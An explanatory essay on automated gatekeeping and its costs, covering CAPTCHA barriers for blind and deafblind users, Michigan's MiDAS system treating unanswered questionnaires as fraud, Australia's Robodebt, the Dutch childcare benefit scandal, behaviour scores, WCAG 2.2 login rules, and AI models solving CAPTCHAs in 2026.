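Google began replacing distorted text with photographs in 2012, and in 2014 it introduced reCAPTCHA v2. The visitor ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot", and Google estimates from browser data and behaviour whether the visitor is human. If the visitor seems likely to be a bot, they must pick the photographs in a grid that match a written description.

An image grid does not require visitors to type Latin letters, but they still have to understand the description of what to select. Like distorted text, a grid is unusable for blind people, and it is hard for people with visual processing disorders.

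The checkbox worked well with assistive technology for a time. But Sajka and colleagues report that many people who navigate by keyboard instead of mouse, as screen-reader users often do, now get a traditional puzzle after ticking it. The puzzle is the system's hardest test, and these users are especially likely to fail it. Blocking cookies or browsing in private mode can apparently trigger the puzzle too. It does not appear every time, since the editors' own tests on Google's demonstration page mostly succeeded.

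### The W3C's note and deafblind users

May wrote his paper for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It was the first version of a document that the W3C was still revising 18 years later. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA publication history* lists nine versions, with more than twelve years between the second, in November 2005, and the third, in July 2018.

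The list of excluded people grew over that time. The 2003 version mainly covered pictures and people who are blind, have low vision or are dyslexic. W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"*, which accompanied the 2005 version, added people who are deaf or hard of hearing. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019) discussed readers of Arabic and Thai. The 2021 draft also covers people with anxiety disorders, for whom a test that routinely takes several attempts may be a barrier in itself. By then its editors had concluded that any interactive puzzle inherently excludes many disabled people, and welcomed newer methods that required no puzzle.

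In 2003 May listed sound among seven possible remedies, but noted that it would not help people who are both deaf and blind. Deafblind people typically read the web on a braille display, which turns text into raised dots. A site cannot offer the puzzle as text without letting programs read it too, and deafblind people can use neither pictures nor audio. The W3C's accessibility guidelines allow CAPTCHAs if a site labels them as such and provides versions for different senses, but a site can meet those conditions and still exclude deafblind people.

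In *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, by the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, 115 of 1,780 respondents in 2026 (6.5%) were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing, although some of them may hear well enough to use audio CAPTCHAs.

Some sites offered human help. In 2003, Yahoo let people who could not read the picture ask its staff to approve their account, which took up to 24 hours. May observed that tickets for a popular concert could sell out in that time.

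### What the user studies measured

Three large studies timed people as they solved puzzles.

| Participants | Puzzle | Typical time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, 2010 | Distorted text | 9.8 seconds | about 87% |
| Paid workers, 2010 | Audio | 28.4 seconds | about 52% |
| Paid workers, 2023 | Distorted text | 9 to 15 seconds | 50% to 84% |
| Paid workers, 2023 | reCAPTCHA image grid | 15 to 26 seconds | 81% |
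| Paid workers, 2023 | hCaptcha image grid | 18 to 32 seconds | 71% to 81% |
| University users, 2022–23 | reCAPTCHA image grid | 10.3 seconds | 93% |

For the 2010 figures, Bursztein and colleagues collected puzzles from 13 picture schemes and eight audio schemes, and had three people answer each one. More than 318,000 answers came from the underground service and at least 1,100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers did not know the correct answers, so they estimated accuracy from agreement. If all three people gave the same answer, they counted it as right, and if all three differed, they assumed that one of them was right. Even with these generous assumptions, audio did badly. All three listeners agreed on only 31% of the audio puzzles, compared with 71% of the pictures, and around half of the workers gave up on the audio tasks.

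Failed attempts also add to the time people spend. A person whose attempts each take *t* seconds and succeed with probability *a* should expect to spend *t* ÷ *a* seconds in total. Google's audio puzzle took 35.2 seconds per attempt and had an estimated accuracy of 35%, so the expected time was about 100 seconds.

Non-native English speakers were slower on picture puzzles generally, and especially on schemes that used words. They averaged 12.8 seconds on reCAPTCHA's pictures of words from scanned books, compared with 9.4 for native speakers. On the website Slashdot's audio puzzle, which spoke an English word and then spelled it out, they took 18.4 seconds, compared with 11.7 for native speakers, and their estimated accuracy was 65% instead of 73%. The comparison was by native language, although later researchers have described it as one between users inside and outside the US.

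The workers' average age was about 29, and over 72% had a degree. The questionnaire covered age, language and education but not disability, so the audio results describe a general pool of online workers. Blind people might do better because they have more practice listening to computer speech, or worse because their screen reader interferes.

Bursztein and colleagues also obtained figures from eBay, where about 98.5% of nearly 14 million puzzles in one week of 2009 ended in a correct answer. Fewer than 1% of those puzzles were audio, so the overall rate would barely have changed even if every blind visitor had failed.

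Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers solve ten current puzzles each. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 65-year-old would take about 3.6 seconds longer than a 25-year-old. The researchers did not test audio puzzles because they had not encountered any when they inspected 200 popular websites. Their summary of participants includes age, country and education, but not disability or native language.

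They also discarded the 50 slowest times for each puzzle, reasoning that those workers had probably switched to another task. Some surely had, but a person using a screen magnifier or a switch control might be just as slow. The researchers say their results apply only to people willing to solve CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) quit before the end.

For *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) ran reCAPTCHA v2 for about 13 months on the pages where people at a computing school of the University of California, Irvine, created accounts or recovered passwords. The 3,625 identified participants learned only afterwards that they had been in a study. About 80% of sessions required only the checkbox, which took 1.85 seconds on average.

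These results are the most natural of the three, and probably the most flattering. The researchers call the students an optimistic sample because they are young and used to CAPTCHAs. The puzzles were set to "easy". The researchers knew participants' subjects and year of study, but not whether anyone was disabled. The system stored a time only if the person eventually submitted the form successfully, so the averages exclude anyone who could not get through. Google's dashboard counted 9,538 sessions, 369 more than the university had records for. Searles and colleagues attribute the gap to refreshed pages and form errors, but a student who gave up on the puzzle would also have left no university record.

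### Screen-reader users' own ranking

The best evidence from blind people in these sources is about how much trouble CAPTCHAs give them, not how often they fail to solve them. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* is based on 1,539 responses from December 2023 and January 2024. CAPTCHAs ranked as the most problematic of twelve website features "by a notable margin", ahead of menus that behave unexpectedly, missing keyboard access and pictures without descriptions. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely as those without to name CAPTCHAs. The order of the list had hardly changed in 14 years.

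WebAIM did not control who answered, so the ranking may not represent all screen-reader users. But most respondents rated themselves as advanced users of both screen readers and the internet, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the ranking. WebAIM's 2026 results do not include a new ranking.

### Why site owners accepted the losses

Programs can copy a site's content, post fake reviews, buy up tickets and open accounts far faster than people can. A site owner might reasonably think that admitting one program, which could open thousands of accounts, is worse than losing one customer. The design target cited by Reddy and Cheng reflects this trade-off by allowing up to one person in ten to fail. Puzzles were also cheaper than Yahoo's manual approvals, which needed staff.

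Most people lose a few seconds to a CAPTCHA, but a small number lose access altogether, which makes the trade-off harder to defend than if everyone had the same one-in-ten chance of failing. Spam that gets in harms the site's owner, while a wrong rejection mostly harms the excluded visitor. May noted that this harm depends on the service, and can range from inconvenience to the denial of basic rights if the site is used for something like voting.

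The argument also depended on programs continuing to fail the puzzles. As programs improved, sites distorted the text further, which made it harder for people to read too. By 2014, programs could read it with over 99% accuracy.

May suggested that site owners give new accounts limited privileges, such as three ticket searches a day or a handful of emails, instead of admitting or rejecting doubtful visitors outright. A program gains little from an account like that, and most people would rarely notice the limit. But to set the limit, the owner has to study how people normally use the site, which is more work than installing a puzzle.

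## Unanswered questionnaires as proof of benefit fraud, 2013 to 2026

Failing to answer a questionnaire could cost an unemployed person in Michigan tens of thousands of dollars, because the state treated the missing answer as proof of deliberate fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency did this with software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which opened to claimants in October 2013. The agency switched off its automatic fraud findings on 28 August 2015, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), one of several court opinions in a long lawsuit by people the agency had accused.

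The agency had reasons to look harder for overpayments. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and that state auditors found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpaid benefits. Penalties also brought in money, and the fund holding fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

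### From a mismatch to seized wages

MiDAS did not use machine learning. It followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The court's December 2020 opinion sets out how a case proceeded:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what a claimant had reported and flagged any discrepancy.
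2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the result was a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information.
4. MiDAS issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
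6. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

The court found that MiDAS had no programming that could tell whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone. Claimants who answered the questionnaire could still be found to have committed intentional fraud, because some of the multiple-choice options led to that finding even if the claimant indicated that the error was unintentional.

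The agency sent electronic questionnaires to people's accounts on its website. Most people checked these accounts only while they were receiving benefits, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, but MiDAS searched records going back six years. Someone who had found work in 2013 had little reason to log in in 2015, whether or not they had been honest. The likelihood ratio of their silence as evidence of fraud must have been close to 1. It may even have been below 1 for some kinds of fraud, since people who were still cheating the agency would have been collecting benefits and therefore checking their accounts.

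### What the questionnaire left out

People who opened the questionnaire could still misunderstand what was at stake. In a 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted a typical form. In it, the agency told the claimant that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" had come up, and warned that it would decide on the "available information" if the claimant did not respond. The agency listed the penalties for intentional fraud, but did not describe the suspected misconduct or explain that silence would itself lead to a finding of fraud. Judge David Lawson concluded that this "woefully falls short" of the notice the law requires.

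CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency to change the questionnaire's title to make clear that it was about fraud, to tell claimants how much money was involved, and to redesign the form so that they would not think answering was voluntary. The new form did none of this, and it left out factual details that the previous one had included. But CSG also proposed removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, and it urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people because they thought the consequences were too harsh.

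### Why people did not answer

The five people who sued in *Cahoo* had different reasons for not answering, and some of their accounts are weaker than others. Michelle Davison, who had chosen paper mail, testified that she had probably moved by the time the agency posted her questionnaire in October 2014. A notice it sent two weeks later came back as undeliverable. She phoned in December and gave her new address, but the agency never resent the questionnaire, and in January it issued another fraud finding. She eventually won a late appeal.

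Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire also went to an old address. The findings against her are labeled "batch", which marks a step MiDAS took automatically. It took some of these steps within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state then collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk conceded she had reported her wages incorrectly, but said it was a mistake.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and, more than a year later, found that she had committed fraud because she had not answered. It billed her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, but admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails and did not read its letters online, because she was no longer seeking benefits.

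Cahoo's case is the most useful one for judging the rule, because she could have looked and did not. Ignoring mail from an agency one no longer deals with is ordinary behaviour, though a stricter observer might call it negligence, and it provides no information about whether she lied on a form in 2013. Hyon Pak had an even more innocent reason for his silence. He answered three questionnaires in 2012 and ignored two more because he thought they were duplicates. The court dismissed his claim in 2021 because it found he had suffered no constitutional injury, though the agency had by then reversed its findings against him.

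Responding did not always stop the process. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested on time, through the agency's website, against a demand for $19,910. Six months later the agency took his tax refund anyway. It reviewed what he had sent only after taking the refund, then concluded that he had been eligible all along and returned the money. Another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, wrote to the agency in 2015 that its earlier messages had not reached him.

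The agency treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud, but people who tried to sort out the problem by phone had little chance of getting through. Undark cites a state audit that found about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

### How many findings were wrong

In December 2016 the agency announced that it had reviewed 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 93% of them (FOX 17, 2016). *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that 20,965 were not fraud. When the agency reviewed the rest, the reversal rate fell to about 47.5% for cases reviewed in the first months of 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The agency published the final results in August 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance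 Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed findings decided by computer, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| All unappealed findings started by computer and referred to an investigator, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure is real, but people have often misdescribed it. In 2019, a federal appeals court attributed it to the state's Auditor General, but the plaintiffs' lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced such an audit report and that the figure in the complaint came from news articles. The final review covered more cases, so its 85% figure is the better estimate for findings that no person had examined.

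Both numbers are shares of accusations that the agency later withdrew, not the rate of false accusations. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how many honest claimants MiDAS never flagged. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the person had not intended fraud but had still been overpaid. In others, the agency had wrongly inferred from the employer's quarterly wage report which weeks the person had worked.

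This is as close as the agency came to separating errors caused by unanswered questionnaires from errors caused by bad data. It did not report in its final account how many of the reversed findings began with an unanswered questionnaire. The two causes would be hard to separate anyway, because they often affected the same person. Khadija Cole said she never received any questionnaire. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, which suggests that someone had divided a quarterly total evenly. Bad data like this could lead the agency to suspect fraud, and it then found intent when the questionnaire went unanswered.

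Carr estimates that the system wrongly accused approximately 40,000 people, which may be somewhat high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency once used the same figure for the number of residents whose cases it was reviewing, before it knew how many it would reverse. Its final review and earlier appeals covered about 67,700 cases and 49,910 people, or roughly 1.4 cases each. The percentages in the table imply about 44,000 reversed findings. If these also averaged 1.4 per person, they would involve a little over 30,000 people. Because most of the original findings were reversed, a developer who used them as examples of fraud to train a new system would be training it mostly on errors.

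### The agency's defence and the courts' response

In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, an agency spokesman named Silfven said that nothing was wrong with the system, that employers had supplied inaccurate information, and that federal rules on timeliness meant the agency "can't wait forever" for a reply. The last point has some force, because if an agency could never close a case without an answer, anyone could keep an overpayment by ignoring the mail. But the agency could have closed cases without a finding about intent. It could have decided from the wage records that someone owed money back, and imposed a fraud penalty only if it found evidence of fraud.

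Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said she turned off automatic findings after employees told her that MiDAS was finding fraud in matters such as late filing. In September 2015, a US Department of Labor official warned her that the agency had to complete an investigation and let the claimant rebut the allegations before making any fraud finding.

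Judge Lawson allowed claims against Geskey and Moffet-Massey over the questionnaires to proceed. A federal appeals court reversed him in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023) and granted both of them immunity without deciding whether the questionnaires were constitutional. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had not lost benefits they were receiving at the time, that the state took their money only months or years after sending notices, and that no earlier case had clearly forbidden this. The court gave weight to the chance to appeal, which is of little use to someone who does not know about the finding.

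The state case ended better for claimants. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could sue the state for money when it violated their rights under the state constitution and no other adequate remedy existed. In January 2024 a lower court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in the *Bauserman* case, in addition to the roughly $21 million the agency had said it was refunding. The money came late for some. Carmelita Colvin's employer had reported, based on second-hand accounts, that she had quit. She told Undark that a sheriff's office had refused to hire her because of the fraud charge, which a judge dismissed nearly six years after the agency made it.

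### Averaged income in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also depended on people answering letters, but it treated a failure to reply differently. The Department of Human Services compared yearly earnings in tax records with the fortnightly earnings people had declared while on benefits. If the figures did not match, the department asked the person to confirm or correct them. If the person did not reply, it typically spread the yearly earnings evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

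For example, a worker might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights would assign A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have.

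In Australia, silence took the place of evidence about income, rather than evidence about intent as in Michigan. The two were not entirely separate in Australia, though, because social security law allowed the department to add the same 10% recovery fee whether a person had knowingly or recklessly given false information or had failed to provide information about their income without a reasonable excuse.

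In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income did not validly establish a debt. The case concerned Deanna Amato, who had learned of her alleged debt when the government took her tax refund. Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy later put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from around 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

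### The Dutch label "intent or gross negligence"

The Dutch tax office labelled some parents who had to repay childcare benefit *opzet/grove schuld* (intent or gross negligence). It refused these parents the usual payment plan, which was based on what a family could afford, so the label could make an otherwise manageable debt ruinous.

Failing to answer requests could lead to this label indirectly. If a parent did not supply the documents the office asked for, it could set their benefit to zero and demand back everything it had paid. For a time, it also treated a debt of more than €3,000 as enough for the label, so a missing document could lead it to presume intent without examining what the parent had intended. It is less clear whether officials also counted an unanswered letter directly as evidence of intent. The Michigan rule was more explicit, since it treated the failure to respond as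 fraud.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, described how the office reclaimed whole years of benefit over small shortcomings, and how parents struggled to find out which documents were missing. Some parents did receive letters and had time to respond, so undelivered mail does not explain their silence. They still may not have been refusing to cooperate, since a parent who sends a folder of receipts and hears only that the evidence is incomplete may not know what else to send.

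### Claimants with disabilities or limited language skills

Ten days is a short time to respond for someone who needs a relative to read a letter aloud, or a translator to explain what a "question of eligibility" means. Disabled people and those with limited English therefore probably fared worse under MiDAS than others did, but the agency's final review did not break down its results by disability or language. The best sign of concern, though indirect, is that The Arc Michigan, a disability organisation, joined the Center for Civil Justice (2020) in a brief supporting the *Bauserman* plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' medical evidence in *Cahoo* concerns the effects of the accusation, not reasons for failing to answer. Cole said that her fibromyalgia had got worse, and Davison said the same of her sarcoidosis.

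The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had used nationality in a model that selected benefit applications for closer checks. People without Dutch nationality are more likely to have trouble reading official Dutch, so the model may have directed extra demands for documents at the people least able to answer them. But nationality is a poor proxy for how well someone reads Dutch, and the finding does not show how many parents failed to understand a letter.

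### What human review changed

Since August 2015, trained staff in Michigan have made all fraud findings, and they contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. The agency committed to sending fraud findings by mail as well as email. Legislators reduced the fines in 2017 and gave people accused of fraud a right to free legal representation.

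Human review helps only if the reviewer can reach a different answer. Agency staff could decide MiDAS cases before 2015, but they applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. In Davison's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one. CSG had proposed that an examiner review each recommendation from the software, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree.

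The state's figures are consistent with investigators providing a real but limited benefit. The agency reversed a smaller share of their findings than of the computer's, but it still reversed 44%. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and may have sent them the ones with stronger evidence.

Dutch officials also checked applications that their model had marked as high-risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials could not see why the model had flagged a person, so they had little basis for disagreeing. The more important change came in October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing repayment rule, so that a parent who could prove part of their childcare costs could keep part of the benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered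 wronged parents at least €30,000 each.

In 2019 Australia stopped raising debts based only on averaged income, and it later refunded people who had paid them. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language when they use automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

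## Behaviour scores and device checks in place of puzzles, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v3, which screens visitors to a website without asking them to do anything. It uses browser data and conduct to compute a behaviour score, which estimates how likely a visitor is to be a bot. In Google's guide for web developers, *reCAPTCHA v3*, scores range from 0.0 for a visitor that is very likely a bot to 1.0 for a visit that is very likely legitimate. Many websites use the score to decide which visitors to challenge.

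### How a visitor gets a score

A website owner adds Google's code to the site's pages. When a visitor logs in or pays, the code sends data about the visit to Google, which returns a score to the website's server. *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* (Roy, 2026) describes several machine-learning models that contribute to this score. Some assess the reputation of identifiers linked to the visitor, some analyse how the visitor interacts with the page, and others examine the device. Slower models analyse behaviour over several sessions, and Google uses their outputs to train faster models that can respond in time.

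A final calibration step adjusts the scores so that a given number keeps roughly the same meaning when Google updates the models. But a score of 0.3 can be accurate for the average visit even if every screen-reader user who gets it is human.

Google suggests that websites start with a threshold of 0.5. There are 11 possible scores, but according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, owners who have not set up billing see only four: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For those owners, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same effect.

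### What happens after a low score

Google generally advises site owners to act in the background instead of blocking people. It recommends asking for a second proof of identity or verifying the person's email address when a login is doubtful, and sending doubtful comments to a moderator.

This is a mild response, closer to a check than a penalty, but the person may never learn that they were flagged. Someone who fails a puzzle at least knows that something went wrong, while someone whose comments are held in a moderator's queue may think that nobody replied.

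Owners can also respond with a puzzle. Since October 2025 they have been able to set a score below which one appears automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*. *Dazed & Confused* found that v3 used the same types of puzzles as v2, so a blind visitor who wrongly gets a low score faces the same barrier as in v2. Owners cannot show the audio version first, according to Google Cloud's *Select challenge types*, so visitors start with pictures and have to switch. If the owner has chosen the hardest setting, the audio is hard too.

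### Why assistive technology might lower a score

Screen-reader users generally navigate by keyboard, so, like simple bots, they may leave no trail of mouse movements. The Luxembourg government's accessibility service warns in *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025) that this causes problems if a developer's idea of a "normal" user leaves out disabled people. Google publishes five reasons for a score. One is that interactions were "significantly different from expected patterns", which could describe a bot or a person using a switch control. None of the five refers to assistive technology.

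Browser settings can also look suspicious. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) lists 132 browser properties that websites may read to detect automation. Some are present only when automation software adds them, but others, such as the text a browser sends to identify itself, also have ordinary uses.

Only small tests have measured how the browser affects the score. *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that visits through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, scored 0.3, which is below Google's suggested threshold. It also reports that the score was always low when a person used a browser controlled by Selenium, a tool for automating browsers. So a human visitor can get a low score because of the browser alone. But Selenium leaves explicit traces that there is no reason to expect from a screen reader, and Google has replaced its models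 many times since 2019.

No independent study appears to report how often behaviour scores wrongly flag people who use assistive technology. It is plausible that these people get lower scores, but that claim rests on reasoning about how they browse. Google has not published the rate either. Roy writes that customers expect a stable false positive rate, but does not give the rate for disabled people or anyone else.

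The effect may be small, because many people without disabilities also use the keyboard to move around a form, and models that follow a visitor over several sessions have more chances to recognise that the visitor is human. However, the W3C editors reported that keyboard users often got a puzzle after ticking the v2 checkbox, though their report concerns an older system and gives no rate.

In May 2026 Google advised developers of iPhone apps to adjust their thresholds if they saw many false positives. Developers can do this only if they hear about the false positives. Websites often put these checks on contact forms, so anyone the checks block may be unable to use the form to complain.

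Some accessibility specialists still prefer scores to puzzles. Tarnoff (2026), in *A11y 101*, advises against using CAPTCHAs for logins, but recommends an invisible service such as reCAPTCHA v3 if a site has to check visitors. Tarnoff would also skip the check for returning visitors whose session is still valid, which spares disabled customers from passing it on every visit. Students in the *Dazed & Confused* study rated the v2 checkbox 77 out of 100 for usability and the image grid 59, so less demanding checks are easier for users in general too.

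### Registering as disabled

hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, offers disabled people an exemption. They register with an email address and save an "accessibility cookie", a small file that lets their browser past the puzzle on websites that use hCaptcha. This can help deafblind people in particular, since a cookie works without sight or hearing.

Unlike other visitors, people who need the exemption have to learn that it exists and register before they can use it. The cookie also marks the browser as belonging to someone who has asked for disability access, which many people would rather keep private. Privacy settings that block cookies from other companies can stop it working, and it does not help on a borrowed computer. Someone with a broken wrist, or an older person who finds the pictures hard to make out, may not think of registering as disabled.

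An exemption also attracts people who want to run bots, which gives the company a reason to limit it. A website that offered everyone an easier route would not need to know who was disabled, but the route would have to be harder for bots to use than for people.

### What WCAG 2.2 requires of a login

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the W3C's main accessibility standard, and many countries' laws draw on them. Version 2.2, published in 2023, added criterion 3.3.8, "Accessible Authentication (Minimum)". It says that no step of logging in may require a cognitive function test, which means a task such as remembering a password, copying out a code or solving a puzzle, unless at least one of these applies:

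- The website offers another way to log in that does not depend on such a test.
- Something is available to help the person complete the test, such as a password manager that can fill in the password.
- The test is to recognise objects.
- The test is to identify a picture, or other content that is not text, that the person gave the website earlier.

The third exception covers the familiar puzzles in which users pick out traffic lights from a grid of images. A stricter criterion, 3.3.9, removes the last two exceptions, but it belongs to the highest of WCAG's three levels, and laws seldom require that level.

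In September 2025, MyGuichet, a Luxembourg government website, had a form with the security question "what is half of 10?" A screen reader can read that aloud, and most blind people could answer it at once. As a step in a login, though, the question would break criterion 3.3.8 unless the website provided help or another way to log in, while a picture grid would not. This is because 3.3.8 mainly protects people with cognitive disabilities. Other criteria deal with blindness, and accessibilite.public.lu notes that picture puzzles still need a non-visual alternative.

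The criterion covers logging in, so a puzzle on a contact form seems to fall outside its wording. The Luxembourg service read its effect more broadly and expected the next version of the European standard EN 301 549, due in 2026, to end CAPTCHAs that test cognitive functions on public-sector websites and apps. The service had found a CAPTCHA on 101 of 821 public websites, and 53 of those used reCAPTCHA's object-recognition puzzles, which the exception would allow.

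A behaviour score is not a cognitive test, so WCAG criterion 3.3.8 does not restrict it, but the criterion can restrict the step that follows a low score. For example, if the website sends a six-digit code, copying it by hand is a cognitive test, so the website should let the person paste it or offer another method.

### AI systems and CAPTCHAs in 2026

By 2026, AI systems could solve many CAPTCHAs, which weakens the case for using these tests. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The best model solved 90% of the CAPTCHAs on plain pages and 62% of a set of harder variants. Four of the eight models read distorted text without error.

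The models did much worse when the test also checked how they clicked and dragged to reach the answer. The model that had been most accurate fell from 88% to 24% on the same types of puzzle, and no model scored above 45%. Developers have since released stronger models. Checking movement also brings back the problem with behaviour scores, because someone with a tremor might solve the puzzle correctly but move in a way that the software flags as implausible.

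Reports about newer models conflict. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a powerful Anthropic model that took so long to pick the odd shape out of a set that the test expired. Schneier had also read unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs. One of his readers, who had spent years in biology, could not pass a level that asked for vegetables.

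Researchers are looking for new puzzles that people still find easier than AI does. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested people and AI models on pictures that make sense only as a whole. People scored 69% and AI 47% at finding hidden objects, but on another task people scored 71% and the best model 88%. If a website used the second task as a CAPTCHA, a person would be about 2.4 times as likely as that model to fail (29% ÷ 12%), so failing would be evidence that the visitor was human.

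Puzzles still stop crude bots, and running a capable AI model for every attempt costs money. But attackers could already buy answers cheaply from people, and AI gives them another way to solve the puzzles. Roy concedes that advances in computer vision let adversaries easily identify traffic lights, and says this is why Google relies on behaviour instead.

According to accessibilite.public.lu, some blind people now use AI language models to solve CAPTCHAs that would otherwise exclude them, and the models have a high success rate. When a website detects an AI model solving its CAPTCHA, the model may therefore be acting for a blind customer.

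### Using a phone as proof

Google's newest alternative to puzzles is to check for a phone. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced in April 2026 a wider security service that includes reCAPTCHA. The service checks most visitors in the background. If it detects potential fraud, the website can check for a human by displaying a QR code to scan with a phone. Google released a preview of this challenge in July. According to Zhen, Google's fraud systems protect over 14 million web domains, so the company's design choices affect a large part of the web.

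The person scans the code with a phone and, on Android, presses a button to confirm. The phone then runs the check in a protected part of its hardware. Someone already browsing on a phone gets a button instead of a code. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, background software that comes with most Android phones. An iPhone needs iOS 15 or 16, depending on the method, though Google's pages differ on the minimum version.

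The technique is a form of remote attestation, in which a device produces a signed description of its hardware and software that its owner cannot alter. In 2023 Google proposed a similar system for web browsers and dropped it after public protest. Doctorow (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, argues that the phone check will make it much easier for services to block people who run independent versions of Android. Doctorow adds that attestation could let websites refuse browsers with add-ons that people with photosensitive epilepsy or low vision use to reformat pages. The article gives no example of Google's phone check refusing anyone over such an add-on.

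Other device checks ask nothing of the person, so there is no question to misunderstand, but someone who fails one may have no way to respond and correct a mistake. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, cannot pay with Google Wallet, and that its developers accuse Google of using flawed security checks to shut out competitors. A payment service has good reason to worry about altered phones, but choosing a different operating system is poor evidence of wanting to commit fraud.

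*Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reported in July that Google is also testing a hand-gesture check. The visitor waves or makes other gestures at a webcam, and software maps 21 points on the hand. People who are paralysed or have no webcam cannot do this. Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* says that visual and audio puzzles will remain for people who cannot use gestures, but these are little help to deafblind people.

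### Who gains from a phone check

A disabled person with a suitable phone may be better off scanning a code than solving a puzzle, because scanning doesn't require reading distorted letters or picking a voice out of noise. The button for people already on a phone looks especially promising, because a deafblind person could in principle find it with a braille display and press it. Pointing a camera at a code on another screen is harder for someone who cannot see the code or whose phone is fixed to a wheelchair. The check still needs to be tested with disabled users, and no such trial appears to have been published.

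For poorer people, the main obstacle is not having a working smartphone. An iPhone from 2015 can meet the requirements because it can run iOS 15. But someone using a library computer because their phone is broken cannot scan the code, and neither can an older person who has never owned a smartphone. A bot without a phone also fails, so a website cannot infer intent from the failure.

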